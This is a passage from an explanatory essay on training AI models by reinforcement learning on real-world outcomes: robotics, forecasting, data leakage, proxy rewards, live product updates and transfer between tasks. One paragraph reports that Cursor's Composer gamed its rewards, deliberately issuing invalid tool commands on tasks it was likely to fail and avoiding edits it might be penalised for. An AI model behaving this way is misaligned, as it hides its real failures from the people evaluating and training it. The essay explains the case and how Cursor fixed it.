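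NVIDIA had not trained GPT-6 Astra on any robot data for the test. This counts against the strongest version of Patel's argument, that models will struggle in any field without a replayable training target. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) connects the model's skill to its improved spatial reasoning, which also let it build 3D models on a computer. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (thezvi) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Fable 5.2 also got better at robot tasks it had never explicitly trained on. Some skill therefore carries over from tasks that are easy to repeat, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published enough about its training to show which tasks those are.

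General models are also slow and expensive. In NVIDIA's test, GPT-6 Astra cost about $36.40 per success when it worked in a continuous coding session. Simpler prompting reduced this to $1.96, but the success rate fell to 66.3% and each decision took around 19 seconds. NVIDIA's own small robot model succeeded only 36.8% of the time but took only milliseconds per decision.

### Learning from a few real attempts

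A model can also learn from practice by keeping notes, without any change to its parameters. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave each model five practice attempts at each of ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model kept only the notes and code it had written, then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. All nine models could steer the robot around packages in a warehouse, and a separate controller kept it balanced. Grasping was much harder. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total. With five practice attempts, the models could learn to use skills they already had, but not to close a three-fingered hand around a plate.

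Sometimes the limit is the software between the model and the robot. In Robocurve's test with real arms, GPT-6 Astra stood up the three bottles in five of ten attempts. With better control software, which let it send several commands at once, it succeeded in ten of ten. The typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the cost per attempt fell from $164 to $13. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the savings in time and cost are too large to be luck. At the faster speed, a developer could collect about four times as many attempts per day.

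Training on real machines usually begins with demonstrations. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from a robotics conference in November 2026, describes a Chinese company, Maniformer, that has collected more than a million hours of people doing real tasks. It pays them about $12 per usable hour to do housework with robot grippers, and it rejects much of what they send. The recordings show how people do the work, but they include none of the robot's own attempts, so training on them can't correct its particular mistakes.

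Researchers at the start-up Physical Intelligence use reinforcement learning directly on robots to improve on what imitation alone achieves, according to Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. Another project, RL-100, has reported 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials. But a robot that has mastered the tasks it practised may still fail in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Robots may also stop needing a person to reset the scene. *AI coding agents taught robots how to install GPUs and cut zip-ties* describes ENPIRE, a system from June 2026 in which coding agents run the training of several real robots in parallel. The agents arrange for the robots to reset each task and check the result. They also read the logs of failed attempts and rewrite the training code.

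Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robotics benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% by November. On more than half the tasks, the best policy still succeeds less than 80% of the time, and even an 80% success rate would be poor for loading a dishwasher.

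### When mistakes cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning needs failures as well as successes, and failures outside a simulator can be expensive. In ThinkingBox, an unauthorised refund disappears when the next attempt starts, but a real hotel would have to recover its money.

Repeated attempts can be expensive when they damage hardware. ChinaTalk reports that the best robot hands from one maker cost $50,000 each. If one attempt in a hundred broke a hand, the 7,200 attempts in Microsoft's training run would break 72 hands, costing $3.6 million. Models also have to learn to be careful. In a separate experiment by Artificial Analysis, seven of the nine models broke a simulated dish at least once after being told it was fragile.

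An irreversible mistake also changes the next attempt. If a pricing agent drives away a shop's best customers, its second attempt starts without them, so the two results aren't comparable. Conditions also change on their own, so a price that failed in January might have worked in June. Patel notes that learning without resets in a changing environment is a well-known unsolved problem in reinforcement learning.

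Rare disasters are the most serious difficulty when attempts are few. Suppose a shortcut saves a little money each time but ruins the firm once in a thousand uses. There is a 96% chance that the disaster never happens in 40 attempts (0.999⁴⁰), in which case the reward reflects only the savings and training makes the shortcut more likely. In 526 million attempts, the disaster would happen about 526,000 times. Developers can include such a disaster in a simulator as often as they like, but only if someone has thought of it.

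Developers can limit the damage by restricting what the policy may do without approval. Microsoft recommends requiring a person's approval for changes that are hard to reverse, though it hasn't measured how much this helps. Approval also slows every attempt, which reduces the number of attempts per year. Newer models make fewer harmful mistakes. On OpenAI's test of computer tasks chosen to provoke such mistakes, the failure rate was 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra, and adding an automatic reviewer lowered Astra's rate to 1.8%.

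Some products have to be used in real conditions before their developers can discover how they fail. Cotra and Narayanan discuss two examples, self-driving cars and agents that book travel, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Waiting for those failures takes time, and customers may not want to experience them.

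## Can a model learn from real results that arrive weeks or years later?

A late result carries as much information as an early one. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions a day, and each proves right or wrong after 90 days. The developer has nothing to train on for the first 90 days, but after that 1,000 results arrive daily, just as they would with no delay. Delay alone is less of an obstacle than having few attempts.

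Delay still hampers training in two ways. First, it limits the number of training steps. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps, each building on the one before, but a policy that waits 90 days for the results of each step can take only four a year. Second, a late result reflects how an older version of the policy performed, in a world that may have changed since. A developer can partly correct for the older version by giving more weight to attempts that the current policy is more likely to make than the older one was. But if the probability of every token in a 1,000-token attempt has risen by 1%, the attempt's weight rises about 21,000-fold (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰), and a handful of attempts outweigh the rest. This reweighting also can't correct for changes in the world, such as a new law or a new competitor.

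Developers can avoid the wait by training a model on past cases whose results people already know, or by basing its reward on an early measurement that usually correlates with the final result. They can also release a product and keep updating it from users' reactions.

### Training on questions that have already resolved

Old cases work best for forecasting. The developer takes a question whose answer is already on record, such as whether a bill passed by June, shows the model only news from before a chosen date, and asks for a probability. The outcome must come after the model's original training data ends, or the model could remember it.

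Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. In a second experiment, they added 100,000 questions written by a program. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because by a second pass it would already have trained on the outcomes it was meant to predict.

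The penalty for each forecast was its Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. This rewards honest forecasts because the penalty is lowest on average when the forecast equals the event's true probability. If an event has a 70% chance, the expected penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 70%, 0.25 for 50%, and 0.30 for 100%.

In any single case, though, the most extreme forecast on the right side scores best, and ordinary GRPO turns this into overconfidence. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and all the forecasts in a group are close to 80%. The event happens four times as often as it doesn't, so updates raise the forecasts four times as often as they lower them. But a small difference between forecasts changes the score four times as much when the event doesn't happen, so the downward updates are four times as strong and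 the two balance. Ordinary GRPO removes this balance by dividing the score differences by the group's standard deviation, which makes all the updates equally strong, and the forecasts climb towards 100%. Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% with ordinary GRPO, compared with 7.9% without the division.

They tested the trained model on 1,265 later questions:

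| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 0.250 |
| The model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| The model after training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 |
| Polymarket price at the same moment | 0.151 |

Training closed about 40% of the gap between the model and the market, though some of that may have come from combining seven forecasts. In a simulation that bet one share on every question, the model would have made $52 and o1 $39. The model's forecasts may therefore have contained information that the prices did not reflect, but the simulation didn't test whether larger bets would also be profitable.

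People wrote the Polymarket questions, which limits how many there are. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) instead used one language model to write questions from old news and another to look up what happened. After training on 5,120 of these questions, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved its Brier score by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179, on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A Qwen3 model seven times its size scored 0.211. The smaller model had a lot of room for easy improvement, because its starting score was barely better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. *Curating the Future* reports that training directly on questions made from news made a model worse, and that selecting the questions carefully reversed this.

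The newest of these projects, *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had a model search the news and make a forecast on several dates before each event, then scored every forecast against the event's outcome. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training cases. On a test with several possible answers per question, the model's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, on a scale from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). A version trained on one date per event reached 0.668. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

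Ye and colleagues also tested finding evidence separately from interpreting it, by giving different models the same articles. The trained model had mostly learned to turn evidence into sensible probabilities. The articles it had found improved other models' scores by only 0.011 to 0.016, but it beat its untrained version by about 0.06 when both used the same articles.

Letting the model keep notes from one date to the next did not help. Training rewarded each forecast separately, so it gave no credit for writing a note that improved a later forecast, another example of the credit assignment problem.

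### How the forecasts compare with people and markets

By mid-2026 the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people. ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation. On September 5, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a four-month forecasting tournament, for the first time. Two other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

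Markets are harder to beat. On some ForecastBench questions, the forecaster receives the current market price and can get a good score by copying it. In a forum post, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 entrants up to August had clearly beaten that price, and that 442 had done worse. The model that Ye and colleagues trained also did worse than the crowd. On a geometric average, it gave the actual outcome about two-thirds of the probability that the crowd gave it.

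These tournament results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning on outcomes, because most of the leading systems are general models with added software for research and debate. One person built the Metaculus winner in less than 150 hours. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports a more direct test, in which the start-up Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 resolved questions. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model rose from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general models in the comparison.

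In the previous tournament, 18.8% of similar questions had come true. Forecasting that rate for every question would have scored 22.3, more than half of the starting score, without any insight into events. Xu et al. (2026) warn in their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that rewards from outcomes alone may teach a model to rely on such base rates. Mantic's model scored well above 22.3, so it had learned more than the base rate.

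### When the answer leaks

The danger in using past questions is that the model may already have the answer. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, collected examples of how this happens:

- A search limited to articles from before 2020 for "jan 6" returned pages about American politics, although the date had no special link to politics until the Capitol riot of 2021. One of the pages simply had the wrong date.
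- GPT-4o denied knowing about anything after October 2023, its official cutoff. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the date of a meeting that took place that month, though it could have guessed this from earlier reports.
- A question can give itself away. If someone in 2025 uses the resolved question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?", the answer must be no, because a yes could not have come before 2026.

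The order of the training questions can also leak information. A model that has learned who won an election can easily infer who won the primary. Mantic's training questions ran to December 2025, while its test questions came from the second quarter of that year. The test questions were new to the model, but training could have taught it something about what happened afterwards. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by testing only on dates after the last training question had resolved.

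A small leak is enough to distort a score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a leak as moving a leak-free forecast some fraction w of the way towards the true answer. This leaves (1 − w) times the original error, and because the Brier score squares the error, the leak removes 1 − (1 − w)² of the penalty. A leak that moves the forecast halfway therefore removes 75% of the penalty.

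Researchers usually look for leaks by checking whether a model scores better on events from before its cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can't determine whether there is a leak, because a model also legitimately knows more about the period near its cutoff. When they ran a similar comparison on five leading models using only events after each model's cutoff, four appeared to have leaks, though none could have seen the answers. Better checks test for a sudden jump in accuracy exactly at the cutoff, or use a second model with a different cutoff as a control. Using these, they found one sign of a leak in leading models and no significant leak in five others that the usual check would have flagged. Leaks are therefore a real danger, but they don't invalidate every test on past events.

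In training, a leak has the same effect as a faulty verifier. If some of the articles reveal the result, the policy gets more reward by looking for leaked answers than by weighing evidence. Looking for leaks doesn't help on questions about the future, because no article contains the answer yet.

### Why decisions are harder to learn from records

Forecasting rain doesn't affect whether it rains, so one recorded result can score any forecast, whether 10% or 90%, and GRPO can compare eight forecasts of the same event. A record of a decision, however, shows only what happened after the option somebody chose. If a doctor prescribed drug A and the patient recovered, nobody knows what drug B would have done.

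With many records, a developer can estimate how a different policy would have performed:

estimated reward = average of (recorded reward × new policy's probability of the recorded choice / old policy's probability of it)

Suppose doctors gave drug B to 1% of similar patients, and the new policy would always give it. Only about 100 out of 10,000 records are useful, and each counts 100 times. If no doctor gave drug B, weighting can't help. The estimate also fails if doctors chose B for reasons missing from the records. For example, if they kept B for the sickest patients but the records don't show how sick each patient was, B will look dangerous even if it saves lives.

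Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes the same problem in politics. A forecaster might correctly say that the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. But that could be because a bad economy helps them win, in which case the forecast can't be used to judge whether voting for them does harm. About a year before that article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at simpler "if" questions than at ordinary ones.

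The institute is now testing AI forecasts of cause and effect with Freeciv, a strategy game. Because Freeciv is a game, researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play it again to see what the other choice would have led to.

Lightning Rod, the company behind the work of Turtel and colleagues, says it trained a model on clinical notes to predict what later appeared in each patient's record. It reports that calibration error (the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) fell by about 70%. A hospital could use such a model to identify patients who are likely to get worse under the usual care, but the forecasts wouldn't show which change in care would help.

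Some decisions hardly affect the result, so they can be treated like forecasts. A one-share bet on Polymarket barely moves the price, so Turtel and colleagues could simulate their profits from old prices. A hedge fund buying millions of shares would change the prices it was trying to learn from.

### Rewarding an early sign of the result

A proxy reward is an early measurement that stands in for the result that matters. It removes the wait and can also be less noisy. For example, if an event with a 70% chance doesn't happen, a forecast of 70% gets a poor score even though it was exactly right. Comparing the forecast with a prediction market price of 70 cents, which is available immediately, would score it correctly.

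In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) first tested how much this noise matters, using arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, the reward compared the model's answer with the true one. In the other, it compared the model's answer with a random target of 100 or 0. If the true answer was 60, the target had a 60% chance of being 100 and a 40% chance of being 0, so the model was trained only on chance results, as in forecasting. After 512 examples, the model gave the right answer about 75% of the time when trained on true answers and 65% when trained on chance results. A model rewarded only for using the right format reached about 67%, so at this scale the noisy results gave no benefit over rewarding format alone.

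Levy then trained small Qwen models on the 512 most heavily traded Polymarket questions, with the current price as the target. Given the same short news summaries, these models came closer to the market price than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. When Levy trained models on actual outcomes instead, they ended up answering 50% to every question. That failure probably makes learning from outcomes look harder than it is, since Turtel and colleagues succeeded with 10,000 questions or more. Levy has since added that the results for outcomes are weaker because the training divided by the standard deviation, which was not yet known to harm such forecasts when some of the experiments took place.

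A model rewarded for matching the market price can become as accurate as the market, but it gets no reward for correcting the market's errors. This kind of proxy also exists only where many people have already made forecasts.

In medicine, pursuing a proxy instead of the real aim can kill patients. During the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs. A model rewarded for steady heartbeats would have learned to prescribe them. Irregular heartbeats had predicted deaths well among untreated patients, but no longer did once doctors began using drugs to suppress them.

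Developers therefore need to check a proxy against final results after training as well as before. They could use the fast proxy for most updates and compare it with the final results as they arrive. This can reveal a bad proxy, but only as quickly as those results come in.

### Updating a product while people use it

Patel complains in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that AI companies waste their best data. He estimates that AI labs use 30% to 50% of their computation to serve users, and says this does almost nothing to improve the model. Yet only this use shows what organisations really want from a model and which mistakes it tends to make in their work.

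The coding tool Cursor already trains its model, Composer, on some of this experience. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version. The whole cycle takes about five hours. Most users react within an hour of a suggested edit, so the rewards still apply to a nearly current version of the model.

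Cursor compared versions by giving them to different users:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These gains are small, but they come from real work, which simulated users can't provide. The signal is noisy, partly because a user normally sees only one answer to a request, so there is no group of eight answers to compare. Jackson and colleagues say that progress takes large batches even when the data is fresh. Whether an edit stays in the code is also only a proxy for its quality, since it may contain a fault that nobody notices for a year.

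Composer learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor had been discarding sessions in which the model gave an invalid command to one of its tools, so the model learned to give one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the model was making fewer and fewer edits. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users than from a simulator. That is true of faults that annoy users straight away, as both of these did to some extent.

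Frequent updates can also cause forgetting. All of a model's skills share the same parameters, so training on what users want this week can damage a skill that hardly any of them used. A release every five hours means about 1,750 a year. If each made the model 0.01% worse at some rare task, no test would detect the change between one version and the next, but after a year the model would be 16% worse (0.9999¹⁷⁵⁰ ≈ 0.84). If the changes were random, with gains as common as losses, they would mostly cancel and typically leave a difference of about 0.4%.

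Comparing each version with a fixed older one, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal a slow decline. Mixing old tasks into the new training data helps prevent it. Both methods cover only the skills that someone thought to include in the tests or the training data. Cursor's tests before each release are a safeguard of this kind, but Jackson and colleagues report no measurements of forgetting, so it isn't clear how well the tests work over hundreds of updates.

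Cursor expects user feedback to become rarer as its agents take on longer jobs and users return only every few hours. Users would then react to a finished piece of work instead of one edit, so each reaction would be more informative but harder to trace to a particular step.

### Science and medicine

Some scientific results take so long that none of these methods helps much. In *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, Patel argues that confirming a correct idea can take decades or even millennia. When Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the solar system in 1543, his circular orbits predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's ancient Earth-centred system. A reward for accurate predictions would have favoured Ptolemy's system. The Earth's motion should cause a tiny yearly shift in the stars' positions, but astronomers did not detect it until 1838.

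Kepler's work shows that a pattern can be checked quickly against existing data, but recognising which ideas will lead to a deeper theory can take decades. He first believed that the spacing of the planets followed from the five regular solids, such as the cube. Tycho Brahe's existing observations showed that this was off by about 10%, and later led Kepler to elliptical orbits. A computer could score guesses like his against Brahe's records in an instant. But Newton didn't explain why the orbits have that shape until 1687, 68 years after Kepler published the last of his three laws.

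Training on the history of science would be difficult because the answers, such as that the Earth goes round the Sun, are already in every language model's training text. A developer could train a new model only on text from before a discovery, but there is far less old text, and the model would be too out of date to replace a current one.

Most research addresses smaller questions than these grand theories do. A standard laboratory plate has 96 wells, so a laboratory that fills ten plates a day can get nearly 1,000 results daily, even if each takes a week to develop. Although these rewards arrive late, there are many of them, and a model could learn from them which molecules stick to a protein.

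Human trials must still test whether the molecule helps patients, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter them never win approval. The last stage alone usually takes one to four years and yields a single result. By then, the model that might have learned from it may have been replaced several times.

AI may be making this wait matter more. Tao told Patel that coming up with hypotheses may no longer be what holds science back. If models produce ideas faster than laboratories can test them, a growing share of those ideas will never receive any reward.

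## Does training on checkable tasks improve performance on the rest?

When nobody can reward a kind of work directly, developers can still hope that a model learns it by training on other work. AI companies are paying for large collections of environments with automatic checks, covering programming, spreadsheets, web browsing and much else. They are betting that training on enough of them will produce general skill that carries over to legal advice, management and other work that no program can score.

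Researchers call improvement on tasks outside the training set *transfer*. One way to put a number on it is to compare it with direct practice:

transfer ratio = (gain on task B after training on task A) / (gain on task B after training on B itself)

If training on tables raises a model's score on logic puzzles by 5 points, and training on the puzzles themselves raises it by 20, the ratio of the two gains is 25%. For training on checkable tasks to improve performance on the rest, this ratio has to be well above zero even when the two tasks look different, and results on unfamiliar work should improve as training covers more subjects. The gain also has to come from more than tidier answers. A freshly pretrained model often rambles or puts its answer in the wrong place. Almost any reinforcement learning fixes these problems, which raises scores on many tests without making the model better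 at the work.

### Training on one subject and testing on others

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, collected checkable problems in six subjects: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation (mostly predicting a program's output without running it). They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one subject at a time, then tested each trained model on all six subjects.

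The model improved at mathematics, programming and science even when it had trained on something else, but it improved much at logic, simulation and tables only when it trained on them directly. The researchers suspect that pretraining explains the difference, because the web has far more text about the first three subjects, so training on almost anything brings out what the model already knows about them. Training on other subjects also helped more on easy tests than on hard ones, with much larger gains on basic programming exercises than on AIME problems.

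Training on mathematics or science questions can help little with zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. Three 7-billion-parameter models that other groups had trained on such questions scored between 0.07 and 1 out of 100 on these puzzles. The model that Cheng and colleagues trained on all six subjects, including the puzzles, scored 39.4.

Two of the benchmarks in that comparison matched none of the six subjects, so they offer a rough test of whether broad training helps with unfamiliar work. At 7 billion parameters, the broadly trained model scored 35.8 on following instructions and 18.6 on LiveBench, a mixed test, slightly below the best of the narrower models (39.6 and 19.8). At 32 billion, it tied on following instructions and led on LiveBench by 34.3 to 28.8. This is weak evidence either way, because the models differed in training recipe as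 well as breadth.

Training only on harder problems can reduce transfer to other tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 21.7% on AIME after training only on difficult mathematics, compared with 15.8% after training on a mixture of difficulties. But on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, it scored 73.1% after training on the difficult problems and 82.3% after training on the mixture.

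Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, once by reinforcement learning and once by supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions to the same problems. These are average scores on four tests of each kind:

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Conversation, instructions and common sense |
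|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Both methods improved other kinds of reasoning, but supervised fine-tuning more than halved the scores in the last column. Huan and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the model's word choices far more than reinforcement learning did, even on requests unrelated to mathematics. Reinforcement learning only adjusts the probability of text that the model itself wrote, so it tends to leave the model's other behavior unchanged. The two runs also differed in who wrote the solutions, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

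About two-thirds of the gain in other reasoning came from a single planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Supervised fine-tuning raised it further, to 68.6%. Such a large jump after practice on mathematics suggests that the untrained model was failing partly because of how it gave its answers. The score for following instructions, which started at 69.2%, rose by less than a percentage point.

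*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 publicly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning and found almost no general benefit. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87% in the subjects each model had trained on and fell by 3.19% in the others. Some models changed much more, including a programming model that gained 30% in its own subject and lost 23% elsewhere.

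Because those models had trained on different mixtures of data, the team also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model three separate times, each on 40,000 problems from one area: mathematics, programming, or professional subjects such as law, finance and medicine. Training on mathematics improved performance in programming, and vice versa, but neither improved performance in the professional subjects. Training on the professional subjects improved performance in mathematics and programming, although it carried over poorly from one profession to another.

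Much of the disagreement between these two studies probably comes from their different starting models. Huan and colleagues began with a freshly pretrained model, which still had to learn how to answer a question. Hu and colleagues excluded such models and chose ones that could already follow basic instructions, so there were fewer easy gains to find. Commercial models can already follow instructions too, so Hu and colleagues' less hopeful result is more relevant to them.

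### Why one subject can help another

A training update is a long list of small changes, one for each of the model's parameters. Suppose g_A is the list that would increase the model's error on subject A fastest, and g_B is the same for subject B. Training on A moves the parameters a small distance η against g_A, and the effect on B is approximately

change in error on B ≈ −η × (g_A · g_B)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If A and B call for similar changes, the sum is positive and training on A also reduces the error on B. If the two call for opposite changes, B gets worse. Two unrelated lists with billions of entries will usually have a sum close to zero relative to their size, so most pairs of subjects should barely affect each other.

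Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, used this formula to choose what the model should practise next. During training, their method compares the recent updates from each subject and favours subjects whose updates agree with the others, as long as the model is still learning from them. Across the same six kinds of subject, it raised average accuracy by 1.6 to 2.8 points over other ways of choosing. The gains were small, but the method took less than 1% more time. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers removed the comparison between subjects.

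Mathematics was one of the least useful subjects to train on for improving performance in the others. Training on tables raised accuracy on simulation by 14.6 points, while the same amount of training on mathematics raised it by only 5. This is a drawback for developers, who rely on mathematics more than on any other subject.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found the reverse a month later. It calculates a minimum accuracy that a trained model should reach on new problems, rather than relying on the test score alone. By that measure, mathematics was the best subject to train on and helped every other subject, with a gain of 25.9 points on general reasoning. Writing database queries was the most isolated subject, and training on it made mathematics 4 points worse.

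The two studies used different models, problems and measures, so neither refutes the other. Together they suggest that how well training on mathematics transfers to other tasks depends on what the model already knows and which problems the developer picks.

### Agents in unfamiliar settings

An agent has more to adapt to than a new subject, since a new environment also changes what it sees and which commands it can use. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained agents in one of five simulated settings and tested them in all five. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model, in percentage points:

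| Trained in | Gain there | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| An online shop (WebShop) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| Questions answered with a search engine | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| A crafting game | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| A grid world (BabyAI) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Averaged over all the settings, the transfer ratio is about 8% for the larger model and about 7% for the smaller one. The average includes cases where training in one setting hurt performance in another. After training in the grid world, for example, the larger model's score in the online shop fell from 28.6% to 10.3%.

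Training transferred well to harder tasks in the same setting. Training only on easy shopping tasks raised the score on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. The agents had apparently learned how the shop works, which helps with any purchase there but with little else. Xi and colleagues got better overall results by training in several settings, either together or in sequence, and training in later settings caused little forgetting of earlier ones. This helps with the settings used in training, but how much it helps with others remains unclear.

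*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning often made agents worse outside their training environment. The size of the drop depended on which environment they were trained in. Agents trained on simulated science experiments generalized best to other environments, and agents trained on a box-pushing puzzle did nearly as well.

Training in more realistic environments may carry over better to other tasks. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes a simulated customer support company with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records of customers, orders and other items. Surge AI, which built it, trained the model GLM 4.6 there and raised its pass rate on new tasks from 25.4% to 36.8%. Scores on three outside benchmarks rose by 4.5% to 7.4%, which is large compared with the 11-point gain in the simulated company. But all three benchmarks test the use of tools, and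 one also concerns retail customer service, so the results show transfer only to similar tasks. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in showing that good environments produce general skill.

### From checkable answers to open conversation

Most of these tests had checkable answers themselves, because that is what makes an experiment easy to score. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested the harder step from checkable problems to open-ended requests. They trained Qwen3-4B on 5,000 requests at a time and changed only the kind of request and the kind of reward. The last two columns give the share of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to a standard one:

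| Training | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 (open requests) | Arena-Hard (harder requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Questions from many subjects, checked by a model | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics clearly improved conversation. The transfer ratio, compared with training on conversation directly, was 45% on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard. Some of the improvement must come from the model learning to answer properly at all, since the untrained model's score of 4.3% left a lot of room for easy gains.

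Training on more checkable problems did not close the rest of the gap. General-Reasoner, which another group trained on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval, about the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. Training on more real conversations raised the score from 34.8% with 1,000 requests to 61.2% with 5,000. The pattern also held for a model twice the size. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge instead, all the scores fell, but the model trained on conversation still led by 13 points on AlpacaEval and by nearly 8 on Arena-Hard.

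The comparison somewhat favours the reward model, because it was trained on people's preferences and so rewards much the same qualities as a judge that picks the more appealing answer.

Training on conversation raised the model's MATH-500 score by 7.6 points, nearly as much as the 8.2 points from training on mathematics. But random rewards once raised a Qwen model's score on the same test by 21 points, so gains on it are weak evidence of new skill. On AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, training on conversation produced about 60% of the gain that training on mathematics did. Developers can combine the two. When Yin and colleagues trained first on mathematics and then on conversation, the model scored 83.2% on MATH-500 and 80.3% on Arena-Hard, better than with either kind of training alone.

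In these experiments, training on checkable tasks helped small models with other tasks, but training directly on those other tasks helped much more. Nearly all the models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and they trained on thousands of problems. The largest laboratories train far bigger models on far more tasks, and transfer could improve with scale. GPT-6 Astra's success with simulated robots is a hint that it does, because the model had no training on robot data for that test.

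### What measures of real work can show

OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, is one of several projects that measure how well the strongest models do professional work. It covers 44 occupations. Professionals compare a document or other file made by a model with one made by an experienced person for the same assignment, without knowing which is which. The best model at launch won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons, and OpenAI reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

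The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, such as animations, architectural plans and small games. Reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Models have improved a great deal since, so that score matters less than the gap between it and the scores on GDPval, a test from the same autumn. Each GDPval task is a defined piece of work with the background material supplied, while a freelance project can take days, involve many kinds of file and fail because of one bad part.

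Neither score isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Each new model also comes with more pretraining, better data, better tools and more computation per answer. The scores also don't measure transfer from checkable tasks, because a developer can use rubrics to train directly on professional documents, and the companies don't publish which tasks they used. A proper test would take two copies of one pretrained model, train only one on checkable tasks, and compare their GDPval scores. The nearest public equivalent is DeepSeek-AI's report on R1, where the training stage with automatic checks added about 6 points on general requests.

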